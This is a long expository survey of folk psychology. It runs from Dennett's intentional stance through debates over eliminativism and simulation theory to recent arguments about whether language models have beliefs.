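# Predicting Behavior from Beliefs and Desires: Folk Psychology from Dennett's Intentional Stance to AI Minds

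## Dennett's intentional stance, 1971 to 1991

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behavior by what someone believes and wants. A friend who wants to sleep at home, and believes that the last train goes at eleven, will leave the party before eleven. People predict a chess program's moves the same way. If it "wants" to keep its queen and "sees" a knight attacking it, it will probably move the queen. The method also works on an AI agent, which is a language model (a neural network trained to continue text, and usually trained further to act as an assistant) that takes a series of actions, such as running programs, to complete a task. If an agent is asked to repair a broken program and the error message names the faulty file, it will most likely open that file. Philosophers call the states in such predictions propositional attitudes, which are mental states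 directed at a statement, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to stop.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued for two decades that whether the chess program or the agent really has propositional attitudes is tied much more closely than it seems to whether we can predict its behavior by attributing them to it.

### Three stances and a recipe

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, set out three ways to predict a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, one works out what the machine will do from its present state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but a computer has far too many variables for anyone to try it. From the design stance, one ignores the materials and assumes the object will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction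 fails if the clock is broken. The intentional stance adds the assumption that the object is a rational agent with beliefs and desires. One then predicts that the computer will make the best move given its information and goals. Dennett thought this was the only practical way to play against the best programs of the day, which had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

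Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) turned the intentional stance into a procedure. The predictor first decides to treat the object as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. The predictor next works out what desires it ought to have on the same grounds, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs.

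Dennett's strategy depends mostly on how we decide what a system ought to believe and want. For beliefs, the rule is to credit the system with every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. If someone sat awake in the room while another person loaded a gun, it would be hard to believe that they didn't know it was loaded. False beliefs need a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, someone may be wrong because a friend misinformed her, and she rightly believed that the friend was clever and had no reason to lie. For desires, we start with familiar ones such as survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain, then add whatever the system believes is a means to these. Language also allows desires so specific that no observer could otherwise guess them, such as a wish for a two-egg mushroom omelet and a half bottle of chilled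 white Burgundy.

Predicting behavior from beliefs and desires requires an assumption of rationality. In his 1971 paper, Dennett describes a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. Everyone can predict that it will go to the cheese, but the prediction assumes that the mouse draws the obvious conclusion from its beliefs and desires. Without that assumption, those beliefs and desires don't rule out its walking up to the cat.

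Dennett stages a contest between an Earthling and a Martian to show how much one can predict with the recipe from very little information. Mrs. Gardner answers the telephone in her kitchen. She greets someone dear to her, who is evidently coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way and drive carefully. The Earthling, who has heard only her side of the call, predicts that a car will stop in the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. To make this prediction, the Earthling needs English, a little knowledge of bosses and dinners, and the assumption that the caller will do what makes sense.

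The Martian is a perfect physicist who never uses the intentional stance. He makes the same prediction as the Earthling, but he has to calculate a vast number of interactions that the Earthling knows nothing about. For instance, the car slows at an intersection five miles from the house and so avoids another vehicle, whose course the Martian has had to plot over hundreds of meters. The Earthling's success looks like magic to him, because he can't see how anyone could know that the driver who got out at the wine shop would get back in.

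The Martian comes from an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Beings who could predict every human movement from physics would no more need to attribute beliefs to people than an engineer needs to attribute them to a thermostat, so perhaps people are believers only to observers with limited minds. Dennett answers that such beings would miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different finger movements and vocal cord vibrations, and the market would respond the same way to any of them. A Martian who calculated only the actual movements would not know that the others would have had the same effect.

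These predictions are usually coarse. A typical chess position offers many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. Someone using the intentional stance can identify those few but often can't predict which one the player will choose. Nor can they predict a stock trader's exact trades, though they may be confident that the trader won't buy utilities today. Dennett considers this coarseness a strength, because a prediction that leaves the details open holds however they turn out, which makes it possible to chain such predictions together. If the US Secretary of State announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB, one could predict the Cabinet meeting, his dismissal, the news conference, the editorials and the letters to the editor.

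### Being a believer

An intentional system is one whose behavior is reliably and abundantly predictable from the intentional stance. In 1971 Dennett claimed only that one can predict such a system by ascribing beliefs to it, and he considered it irrelevant whether the system "really" had them. By 1981 he had dropped this caution. He held that being predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer, and that to believe a given thing is to be an intentional system whose best, most predictive interpretation includes that belief. This view is usually called interpretationism, and philosophers have since applied it to language models. Dennett accepted the label with some reluctance because he also considered himself a realist. He argued that anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

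An obvious worry is that the definition lets in everything, even the lectern in a lecture hall. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. Dennett excludes the lectern because this interpretation adds no predictive power. We already knew that the lectern would stay put, and made up the belief and desire to fit.

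The thermostat is harder to dismiss, because ascribing beliefs to it helps predict its behavior, at least for people who do not know the mechanism. But it is too generous to credit it with even half a dozen beliefs, about such things as whether the room needs warming or the boiler is running, because nothing in the device is specifically about heat. The same mechanism, connected to other inputs and outputs, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Strictly, it can "believe" only that something is too much one thing or too much another.

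Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat more connections to the world. It gets an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, an ear that can hear complaints, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is likely to be cold. It can also choose its fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device more complex inside and leaves fewer other jobs it could do, until there is practically only one niche in which it would work and only one sensible reading of its states. At that point, according to Dennett, one says that it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in, although he finds no single moment in the process when it acquires them.

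This makes belief a matter of degree, which some of Dennett's sympathizers did not want. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule, that we may talk of beliefs and wants only where doing so unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. The rule would allow such talk about a mouse, which can escape a cat in any number of ways, but not about a thermostat, because an engineer can already describe everything it does in one sentence.

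### When a pattern is real

The argument so far depends on behavior having an objective pattern, which the Martian misses. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains what makes a pattern real. Suppose a frame of 900 dots has ten rows of ninety, and each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, so that the frame shows five black bars. Transmitting the frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, while transmitting the rule takes far fewer. If one percent of the dots are then flipped at random, the rule plus a list of nine exceptions still reproduces the frame exactly. Ten bits are enough to locate any one dot among 900, so the exceptions add only about 90 bits.

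Recording the exceptions takes more bits as the noise increases. If each dot flips with probability p, even the best code needs on average about 900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits to record which ones flipped. That is roughly 730 bits at 25 percent noise and the full 900 at 50 percent, where the bars have vanished and the rule no longer shortens the description. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

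For many purposes one can leave out the exceptions. "Bars, with 25 percent noise" gets one dot in four wrong, but a gambler who used it to bet on the next dot would still get rich if he allowed for the errors when setting the odds. Dennett imagines two such gamblers. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he calculates much more but has to allow for only 5 percent error. Brown may say that his pattern is the real one, but Jones can reply that he wins money with his. People have made money selling astrology, but it fails this test because nobody has made money by betting on its patterns.

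Folk psychology, in Dennett's view, is a pattern of the kind that Jones uses. If you throw a brick at someone, he will duck, and nobody will ever predict this by tracing photons from the brick to the eye and signals from the eye to the muscles. Dennett uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a single rule about their neighbors, to show how much calculation such a pattern saves. An arrangement of some ten trillion cells could in principle work as a computer, and so could play chess. One could predict the next move by calculating every cell through a few hundred thousand steps, or by working out White's best move.

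The test has two complications, the first of which Dennett raised himself. Brown and Jones might attribute different beliefs to the same woman, Ella, and predict her behavior about equally well for years, yet disagree on whether she will kill herself. If she does, Jones, who predicted she wouldn't, can dismiss his error as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. Dennett accepts that there may then be no deeper fact about which set of beliefs is really hers. This large concession separates his "mild realism" from the view that beliefs are definite items in the head.

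The other comes from the philosopher Tyler Millhouse. The Santa Fe Institute's *Really real patterns* describes his argument that a short description is not enough, because the data often need interpreting before anyone can compress them, as when scientists turn brain-scan readings into a map of brain activity. This matters a lot for belief, because an interpreter who is free to decide which movements count as which actions can make almost anything look purposeful, which was the problem with the lectern.

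### People who reason badly

People often reason badly, so a method that assumes rationality ought to fail on them. The philosopher Stephen Stich argued this in 1981, in a paper now reprinted as Stich (2011), *Dennett on Intentional Systems*. In one example, a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little change. Applied strictly, the method would require a belief or desire that makes this rational, such as a belief that a quarter is worth 23 cents or a desire to cheat. The obvious explanation is that he is not yet good at sums. In another, an astronaut forgets to allow for an asteroid he can see through the window and sends his craft into a spin. In a third, a man with a severe chocolate allergy buys a chocolate bar and eats it. Folk psychology easily describes these mistakes, which a perfectly rational agent could not make.

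Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings, a hard line and a soft line. On the hard line, we can't explain behavior by beliefs where it isn't rational, and must fall back on the design stance, as an asylum attendant may do with a patient. Natural selection supposedly keeps such cases rare, since a capacity for belief would be useless unless most of the beliefs it produced were true. Stich denies this, since an animal that falls ill once and then treats every similar food as poison will have many false beliefs and may live longer because of them. Fodor and Lepore add, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, that if evolution did guarantee mostly true beliefs, this would be a fact about animals, discoverable like any other, and would not support the idea that belief depends on interpretation.

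The soft line, which *True Believers* recommends, is better. On this approach, we start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward as the case requires. Stich would drop the ideal altogether. On his account, people measure others against themselves, so they have difficulty only with unfamiliar mistakes. One problem with this proposal, as Fodor and Lepore point out, is that a three-year-old can suspect that a parent has beliefs about some philosophical distinction, even though no state the child could be in would lead the child to voice them.

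The discussion of noise in *Real Patterns* only partly rescues the idealized version. It accounts for random slips, but Stich (1985) discusses experiments in which people seem to depart from the norms of reasoning systematically, and a systematic error is itself a pattern. Someone who knows that the boy forgets to carry will predict his next wrong answer better than an interpreter who assumes sound arithmetic, much as Brown beats Jones. The most predictive interpretation of a person will therefore include that person's particular failings. But as Dennett had noted in 1971, each exception makes the predictions more cumbersome, until the interpreter is no longer assuming rationality at all and has slid into the design stance.

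### Good answers from a lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block imagined the opposite case, faultless behavior with no intelligence behind it. His *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) begins from the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The number of strings of sentences that someone could type in an hour is very large but finite. Block supposes that a large and clever team goes through them all and stores on tape only those that read as conversations in which the second party always makes sense. To give the answers some character, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

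The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue this way for the full hour. Block says it still has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever remark beforehand.

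Block was arguing against the behaviorist idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to any input. But his machine is also a problem for Dennett. Aunt Bertha's beliefs and desires would predict its output very well, so it seems to qualify as a believer by Dennett's 1981 standard. Stich found a similar problem in Dennett's own writings. Dennett had conceded that we would change our minds about certain "people" if they turned out to be puppets under remote control from Mars. The puppets would be exactly as predictable as before, so something other than predictability must explain the change of mind.

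The natural objection to the lookup table is its size. Block estimates that, with 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words and a conversation of 100 sentences, the table would need 10^1500 entries, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since a claim about what intelligence is must hold in every possible case. Adding that an intelligent system must avoid such explosive growth does not help the objection, because that is a condition on internal processing, and Block's point was that internal processing matters. Ben-Yami rejects this conclusion in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the nature of the machine's linguistic behavior, not of its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

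Dennett could give a different kind of reply, based on *True Believers*. He insists there that his criterion, though it looks shallow, severely constrains what a real believer can be like inside, because designs that try to cover every contingency by brute force outgrow any machine that could run them. This is true of the actual world, but it doesn't refute Block's logical point. Predictability looks too weak to define belief, but it is much better as evidence of belief, since anyone who meets a system that converses sensibly at length on any subject can rule out a complete table of responses on size alone.

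A shorter Turing Test rules out fewer simple programs. Block recalls a program of about two hundred lines, written by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning the user's sentences around. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block suspects that a modest table of stored replies, combined with such tricks, might do as well in a Turing Test as most people would.

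### The pattern outside and the pattern inside

Dennett separates two claims that "folk psychology works" can express. The first is that describing people by their beliefs and desires picks out a real pattern in what they do. He regards this as confirmed beyond reasonable doubt. The second is that a pattern of roughly the same shape inside the brain produces the pattern in behavior. On this view, each belief has its own internal state, built from parts as a sentence is built from words, and reasoning consists of causal steps from one such state to the next. Jerry Fodor, the leading defender of this idea, called the inner code a language of thought.

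Correctly predicting behavior from beliefs and desires does not necessarily show how the mind produces that behavior. In the 1971 paper, Dennett bets that more than nine hundred out of a thousand American mathematicians would say thirty-five if he asked them for seven times five. He would win, but he would learn nothing about how mathematicians multiply, because any competent creature that understood the question and wanted to get it right would give the same answer.

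Support for inner sentences has to come from a different argument, and in 1981 Dennett thought there was a respectable one. The brain is finite and compact, yet it copes with an almost unlimited range of new situations. The argument goes that it must therefore use an economical system of representation that can be extended without end, and the only known model of such a system was human language. Dennett expected some diluted version of the inner-sentence hypothesis to prove correct, but he warned that "what else could it be?" is a reason to investigate a theory, not proof of it.

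By 1991 Dennett had an alternative, which he illustrated by producing a second set of striped frames in a different way. He scattered black dots loosely around five centers, then repeatedly picked a small window at random and gave all the dots in it the majority color. Fairly crisp bars emerged, although no step was an instruction to draw one. He suggested that beliefs might get their sharp outlines in the same way, when people force a messy, continuous inner reality into separate words. Paul Churchland had already proposed a similar picture of the brain, but drew the much harsher conclusion that folk psychology is a false theory.

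## Is folk psychology a false theory, or not a theory at all? 1981 to the 2000s

Churchland's conclusion requires folk psychology to be a theory, so he begins by arguing that it is one. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Churchland (1981) reconstructs several of its laws, including one that links desire, belief and action. Someone who desires that p, believes that if q then p, and is able to bring about q will bring about q, barring conflicting desires or preferred strategies. If p is sleeping at home and q is leaving the party before eleven, the law correctly predicts that the friend with a train to catch will leave before eleven.

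Churchland compares this law with the law of physics that a body of mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m. He finds that the two have the same structure, except that the physical law has slots for numbers and relies on arithmetic, while the psychological law has slots for propositions and relies on logic. He concludes that folk psychology is an empirical theory, even if the people who use it have never put it into words. On his view, we posit beliefs and desires to explain behavior, much as physicists posited molecules to explain the behavior of gases.

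An empirical theory can be so wrong that the things it posits turn out not to exist, as happened with phlogiston, the substance that burning objects supposedly gave off. Eliminative materialism is the view that beliefs and desires will also turn out not to exist, and that a completed neuroscience will replace them instead of explaining them.

### Three charges

Churchland grants that people predict each other remarkably well. He objects, first, that folk psychology leaves much unexplained, including mental illness, differences in intelligence, how people catch a fly ball on the run, and sleep, which takes up a third of our lives. Learning troubles him most, because if it consists of storing and manipulating propositional attitudes, it is hard to see how infants and animals learn, or how anyone acquires the ability to form such attitudes.

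He also thinks the theory has barely improved in 2,500 years. We explain behavior about as well as Sophocles did, and the main change is that we apply the theory to less. People once thought the wind was angry and the moon jealous, but now they explain only humans and the higher animals this way. In his view, folk psychology's worst failing is that it doesn't connect with the other sciences. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience are growing into a single account of human beings, and beliefs and desires have no visible place in it.

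Churchland concludes that a theory with such a record is "a serious candidate for outright elimination", but he doesn't claim that this proves folk psychology false.

Churchland has to explain how a false theory could predict so well. He imagines a future neuroscience that describes a person's state as a solid in a space of four or five dimensions. Any sentence the person would agree to is a one-dimensional projection of that solid, like a shadow on a wall. These projections carry enough information for people to communicate and make rough predictions, though nothing inside the head obeys the laws of belief and desire. Dennett could accept nearly all of this, since on his view a projection that is useful enough counts as a belief.

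### The alchemist's defense

The most popular defense of beliefs at the time came from functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causes and effects rather than by what it is made of. On this view, Martians or computers could have the same beliefs as us without having neurons like ours, so no discovery about neurons could show that beliefs don't exist.

Churchland replies that this kind of defense could save any theory, however bad, and he gives alchemy as an example. Alchemists explained the properties of substances by four spirits, one of which, mercury, made metals shiny and easy to melt. When atomic chemistry arrived, an alchemist could have claimed that "ensouled by mercury" had always referred to a functional state, namely the disposition to reflect light, to liquefy when heated and to unite with other matter in the same state. Many materials do have these dispositions. Alchemy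 would then describe a level of organization, and no finding in atomic chemistry could refute it. Alchemists could even claim to make gold, if anything that behaved roughly like gold counted as gold.

Jackson and Pettit (1990), in *In defence of folk psychology*, treat the functional character of belief as a strength. They argue that the Taj Mahal has no beliefs because it doesn't satisfy the theory. People do satisfy it, and the evidence for this is unusually strong because the theory is purely functional. An alchemist could defend a theory of metals in the same way. The two cases differ, if at all, in how much people's success depends on the theory. Churchland says that alchemists owed their limited control over materials to tricks learned from a master, and that their theory lagged behind their practice. People who predict behavior they have never seen, as the Earthling did from half a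 telephone call, seem to rely on the beliefs and desires they attribute.

Dennett and others objected that folk psychology describes an ideal of rationality, which people's failures can't refute. Churchland answers that the laws of folk psychology depend on logical relations only as the gas laws depend on arithmetical ones, and that this doesn't make either set of laws a standard for how things ought to behave. Another objection is that eliminative materialism refutes itself, because asserting it expresses a belief. Churchland compares this to telling a seventeenth-century skeptic that anyone who denies the existence of vital spirit must be dead, since both arguments assume the theory in dispute.

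### What a theory of action has to explain

In *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, Horgan and Woodward (1985) answer each of the three charges. They see no reason why a theory designed to explain ordinary actions should also explain sleep or how people catch a ball, since those may have very different explanations. Scientists have often guessed wrongly about which phenomena a single theory should explain. For example, people once expected a theory of optics to explain facts about the eye and the mind, and this held optics back. Horgan and Woodward add that psychologists have built detailed theories of perception, memory and learning out of concepts much like belief and desire.

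As for stagnation, they suggest that folk psychology has changed. Europeans of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries probably explained behavior more by fixed character, while their descendants appeal more to circumstances and unconscious motives. In any case, someone explaining a neighbor's behavior is like a detective, who applies general truths to a particular case rather than looking for new ones. People have believed for thousands of years that a rock can shatter a pot, and the age of the belief doesn't count against it.

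Horgan and Woodward agree that folk psychology probably can't be translated into neuroscience term by term. But they argue that it could still be true, because each particular belief could be some event in the brain even if no law matched kinds of belief with kinds of brain event. The philosopher Donald Davidson had defended this view. Similarly, each order that Dennett's stockbroker places is some physical movement, though no single kind of movement is common to them all.

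The reply about sleep seems right, and it considerably weakens the first charge. The reply about neuroscience shows only that beliefs could exist without fitting neatly into brain science, and gives no reason to think they do.

### Looking for one belief in a network

A theory can be badly wrong about things that exist, as Ptolemy's was about the motions of the planets. Errors in folk psychology therefore wouldn't be enough to show that beliefs don't exist. For this reason, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, look for a conflict between neural networks and something central to the idea of belief.

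They find it in the assumption that beliefs and desires are separate states, each with its own meaning and able to cause behavior while others play no part. For example, Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she can do both at her office. If she goes there, we assume that there is a fact about whether one desire, the other, or both caused her to go. We also assume that someone can wake from a nap having forgotten only where the car keys are.

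Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small network to judge sixteen statements about animals, ten true and six false. Each statement, such as "Dogs have fur", entered the network as a string of sixteen ones and zeros. The signals passed through four intermediate units to a single output unit. Training adjusted the strengths of the connections until the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

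No single part of this network is the belief that dogs have fur. Every answer draws on many connections, and each connection helps to store many statements, so it makes no sense to ask whether one stored statement caused a given answer. When the researchers trained a second network with one more statement, "Fish have eggs", its connection strengths differed throughout from those of the first. If human memory works like this, they argue, there is no fact about which of Alice's desires made her go to the office, and the words "belief" and "desire" don't refer to anything in her head.

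One could reply that the belief that dogs have fur is the network's lasting disposition to produce a certain pattern of activity in its four intermediate units when it judges that dogs have fur. The disposition is a better candidate than the pattern itself, because people keep thousands of beliefs for years, even while asleep, and a network has only one pattern at a time. Ramsey and colleagues answer that all these dispositions depend on the same connections, so one can't be active while another is inactive. They concede that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone found a hidden code that stored each statement separately.

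Their claim is also conditional, since they take no position on whether human memory works this way. Dennett and others doubted that such a network could learn thousands of statements, though language models have since removed that doubt. But the argument depends on reading a good deal into the ordinary idea of belief. For Dennett, "she believes the keys are in the refrigerator" summarizes a pattern in what she does, and anyone who agrees can accept the network as a model of memory and still say that she has the belief.

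### Predicting by pretending

Churchland and most of his critics agreed that folk psychology is a theory. The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently questioned this in 1986, and Alvin Goldman joined them in 1989. They proposed that people predict each other's behavior by simulation, using their own minds as a model of someone else's.

To predict what the friend at the party will do, a simulator pretends to want to sleep at home and to believe that the last train goes at eleven. The simulator feeds these pretended states into his or her own decision-making system, which produces a decision to leave before eleven. Rather than act on this decision, the simulator predicts that the friend will leave. This requires no law about desire, belief and action, because the simulator uses his or her own decision-making in place of the law.

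On the rival view, theory-theory, the predictor reaches the same answer by applying something like Churchland's law to the friend's belief and desire. According to Stich and Nichols in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, every version of theory-theory holds that people rely on an internal store of information, or misinformation, about how minds produce behavior. This information need not consist of sentences, and a neural network could hold it.

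Applying a theory and simulating would work differently on an unfamiliar mind. Churchland imagined a Martian, with a psychology very unlike ours, who learns the laws of folk psychology and correctly attributes beliefs to humans. A Martian who simulated us would learn only what a Martian would do in our place.

People can also use simulation to explain an action that has already happened. Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, discuss a stranger who walks up to a restaurant table and speaks in a foreign language. He may want to ask the diners something and believe that they speak only that language, or he may want to impress them or make them laugh. The simulator tries out such combinations of beliefs and desires to see which would lead to the same act, and discards those that don't fit the man. Many usually remain, and Gordon's rule is to choose the one that requires the least pretending.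 Under this rule, people assume that others see the world as they do until the others' behavior suggests otherwise.

Gordon and Goldman point out that nobody has managed to state the supposed laws accurately, which is odd if everyone uses them constantly. Stich and Nichols reply that linguists haven't produced a complete grammar of any language either, although speakers easily judge whether sentences are grammatical. Goldman also doubts that children could learn such an elaborate theory by the age of four or five. One difficulty for simulation is that nobody can pretend to believe that the cookies are in the jar without already understanding what believing is. Goldman concedes that simulation probably can't explain that understanding. Gordon thinks it might, by treating "Smith believes that Dewey won the election" as an invitation to play Smith and then say "Dewey won the election".

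### Maxi's chocolate and Sally's marble

In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children aged three to nine about a boy, Maxi, who puts chocolate in one cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to another. The children had to point to where Maxi would look for it. In two such stories, none of the three-year-olds pointed to the original place both times, while 57 percent of those aged four to six and 86 percent of those aged six to nine did.

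In 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used a similar story in which a doll named Sally leaves a marble in her basket and another doll moves it. Of 27 typically developing children averaging about four and a half years old, 23 knew that Sally would look in the basket, as did 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome. Only 4 of 20 autistic children did, although the autistic group had a higher average mental age than the other two groups.

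Many theory-theorists conclude that three-year-olds have an incomplete theory. The children know that people act on what they want and see, but don't yet understand that a belief can be false. Simulation theorists reply that a young child simulates Maxi without setting aside the child's own knowledge of where the chocolate is. They also point to the autistic children, who tend to engage in little pretend play, so one would expect them to fail if predicting Sally requires pretending. The success of the children with Down syndrome is harder to explain if the prediction requires building a theory.

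Leslie proposed a third explanation, that a specialized mental mechanism underlies both pretending and thinking about beliefs. The results fit this too, so the false-belief task is better evidence of when children learn to predict what mistaken people will do than of how they do it.

### The lottery tickets

A more direct test uses situations in which people behave in ways few would expect. Nichols, Stich and colleagues argue in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation* that someone who predicts behavior with a theory should go wrong wherever the theory lacks the relevant information. The missing information shouldn't matter to someone who predicts by simulation, because their own mind would respond in the same surprising way.

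They chose an effect that the psychologist Ellen Langer reported in 1975. Langer sold one-dollar lottery tickets to office workers, letting some choose their ticket and handing the others theirs. When she later asked what they would sell for, the choosers wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96. Ten of the choosers had at first refused to sell, compared with five of the others.

Nichols and colleagues repeated the experiment and again found a difference. Other participants watched a videotape of someone receiving a ticket and being asked for a price, and predicted the answer. Their predictions didn't show the difference, which suggested they weren't simulating.

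In *Choice or No Choice*, Kühberger, Perner and colleagues (1995) tried to reproduce the original difference in four experiments and failed each time. They concluded that the difference depends on an unknown combination of conditions and can't be used to test simulation until it is better understood. Perner had helped invent the false-belief task.

Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, reply that the observers in their own study could see on the videotape whatever caused the difference, so a good simulator should have reproduced it, however rare it is. They also suggest that Americans may respond differently from Kühberger's participants, who were presumably Austrian. Their reply is fair if the difference they found was real. But four failures to reproduce it make it more likely that it arose by chance, in which case the observers were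 right not to predict it. It is also unclear what the effect consists of. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) note that people who chose their ticket may have been reluctant to part with it even if they didn't think it was more likely to win.

Nichols and colleagues had better evidence from an experiment by George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler, in which people had to predict their own behavior. Students examined a mug and said how much money they would want for it if they owned it. They then received the mug and a real chance to sell it. In one group, students predicted an average price of $3.73 but then asked for an average of $5.40. Students who had made no prediction asked for $6.46. Because the simulator and the target were the same person, differences between two minds can't explain the error.

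A simulation theorist can still answer that imagining a mug is yours doesn't make you attached to it, so the error came from the pretended input and not from the procedure. Theory-theorists can explain any mistake just as easily by saying that folk psychology lacks the relevant fact. Because either side could account for a wrong prediction, experiments of this kind were unlikely to settle the matter.

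### Hybrid accounts, and Churchland's target

By then even the critics of simulation accepted it in some cases. In *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, Nichols and colleagues found it plausible that we predict which sentences other English speakers will accept by checking how the sentences sound to us. Inference is another promising case. If Sven believes that all Italians like pasta and learns that Maria is Italian, we can predict his conclusion by drawing it ourselves from the same premises.

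In their 2003 book *Mindreading*, Nichols and Stich proposed that we simulate other people's inferences but use stored information for other tasks, such as working out what someone wants. Goldman's *Simulating Minds* (2006) also combined simulation with theory but gave simulation the main role. Heal had limited her version of simulation to cases where one thought rationally supports another, so surprising facts about lottery tickets were irrelevant to it. Stich and Nichols replied to her in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, arguing that there were now so many varieties of simulation that it was no longer useful to ask which side had won.

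Stich and Nichols concluded in 1992 that if people predict behavior by simulation, Churchland has no theory to call false, since a procedure can work badly but can't be false. Stich withdrew this conclusion a year later in *What is Folk Psychology?* (Stich and Ravenscroft 1993), crediting Ravenscroft for the change of mind. The paper distinguishes two meanings of "folk psychology": whatever in the head produces our predictions, and the generalizations about minds that nearly everyone accepts. One such generalization is that a person at a bar who wants to order a beer, and has no stronger conflicting desire, will typically order one. People would still accept these generalizations even if they made all their predictions by simulation, and the generalizations could still be false.

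Eliminative materialism therefore remains viable, but its target is less interesting, because these generalizations may have little to do with how people predict each other. Simulation theory also weakens the best evidence that folk psychology's defenders had for the generalizations, which was that people who rely on them predict so well. If people predict by simulating each other instead, their success shows mainly that human minds work alike.

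## Do language models have beliefs? 2022 to 2026

People routinely predict what language models will do by attributing beliefs and desires to them. If people predict each other well mainly because their minds are alike, it is unclear why this should work with a language model. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give an example in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Google's model Gemini gets confused because it "thinks" a project uses one software tool when it uses another, so the programmer names the right tool in the prompt and tries again. Guesses like this take no effort and often get the desired result.

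### Libraries, librarians and actors

In 2022 the AI researcher Murray Shanahan warned against taking talk of language models' beliefs literally. If someone asks a model who first walked on the Moon and it answers "Neil Armstrong", it has in effect predicted which words are likely to come next in human writing. In 2023 Shanahan and two colleagues suggested that a model, like an actor, plays the part of a character who has beliefs.

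One of their examples is the game of twenty questions. An honest human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model may not have picked anything when it says it is ready. If someone reruns its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies. Researchers later tried a similar game in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, and the models struggled to keep to a target they had supposedly chosen in secret.

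Interpretationists take the opposite side. Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) examines the idea that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, and has no beliefs. The paper shows that this idea explains more than one might expect. A photocopied biography refers to Shakespeare because its author did. A program that replaced the names in a sentence at random might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but still meaningful because the words and grammar come from human writing.

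The idea has trouble explaining how a model can invent a new name for a new thing. Nobody used that name for that thing in the text the model learned from, so the name can't have inherited its reference. If the model had beliefs and intentions, it could refer to the thing as people do. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that if interpretationism is true, there is evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They add that this wouldn't make the models conscious, or even intelligent. In 2025 Lederman and Simon Goldstein went further in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, arguing that attributing beliefs and desires to ChatGPT predicts its behavior well enough for it to count as having them.

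Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein had set a stricter standard in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), which required internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act on them. Block's lookup table would fail the first requirement however well it conversed, but Goldstein and Levinstein thought language models probably met it. Part of the evidence is that a network trained on the board game Othello keeps an internal representation of the board, a finding Richard Ren and colleagues also cite in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025). Goldstein and Levinstein found the evidence on dispositions to act inconclusive.

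### Four standards for an inner belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards an internal state should meet to count as a belief. Researchers usually look for such states with a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model treats a statement as true.

- **Accuracy:** the state should mostly match the truth on subjects the model knows about.
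- **Coherence:** the states should fit together logically. If a model treats a statement as 90 percent likely, it should treat the opposite as 10 percent likely.
- **Uniformity:** the model should mark truth in the same way whether the subject is geography or medicine.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the state, so that changing the state changes what the model does.

Accuracy alone would prove little, because a probe might be detecting something that usually accompanies truth, such as whether most people would agree with the statement. The standards also allow the kind of network that Ramsey, Stich and Garon described, which doesn't store each belief in a separate part, as long as it has a common way of marking statements as true.

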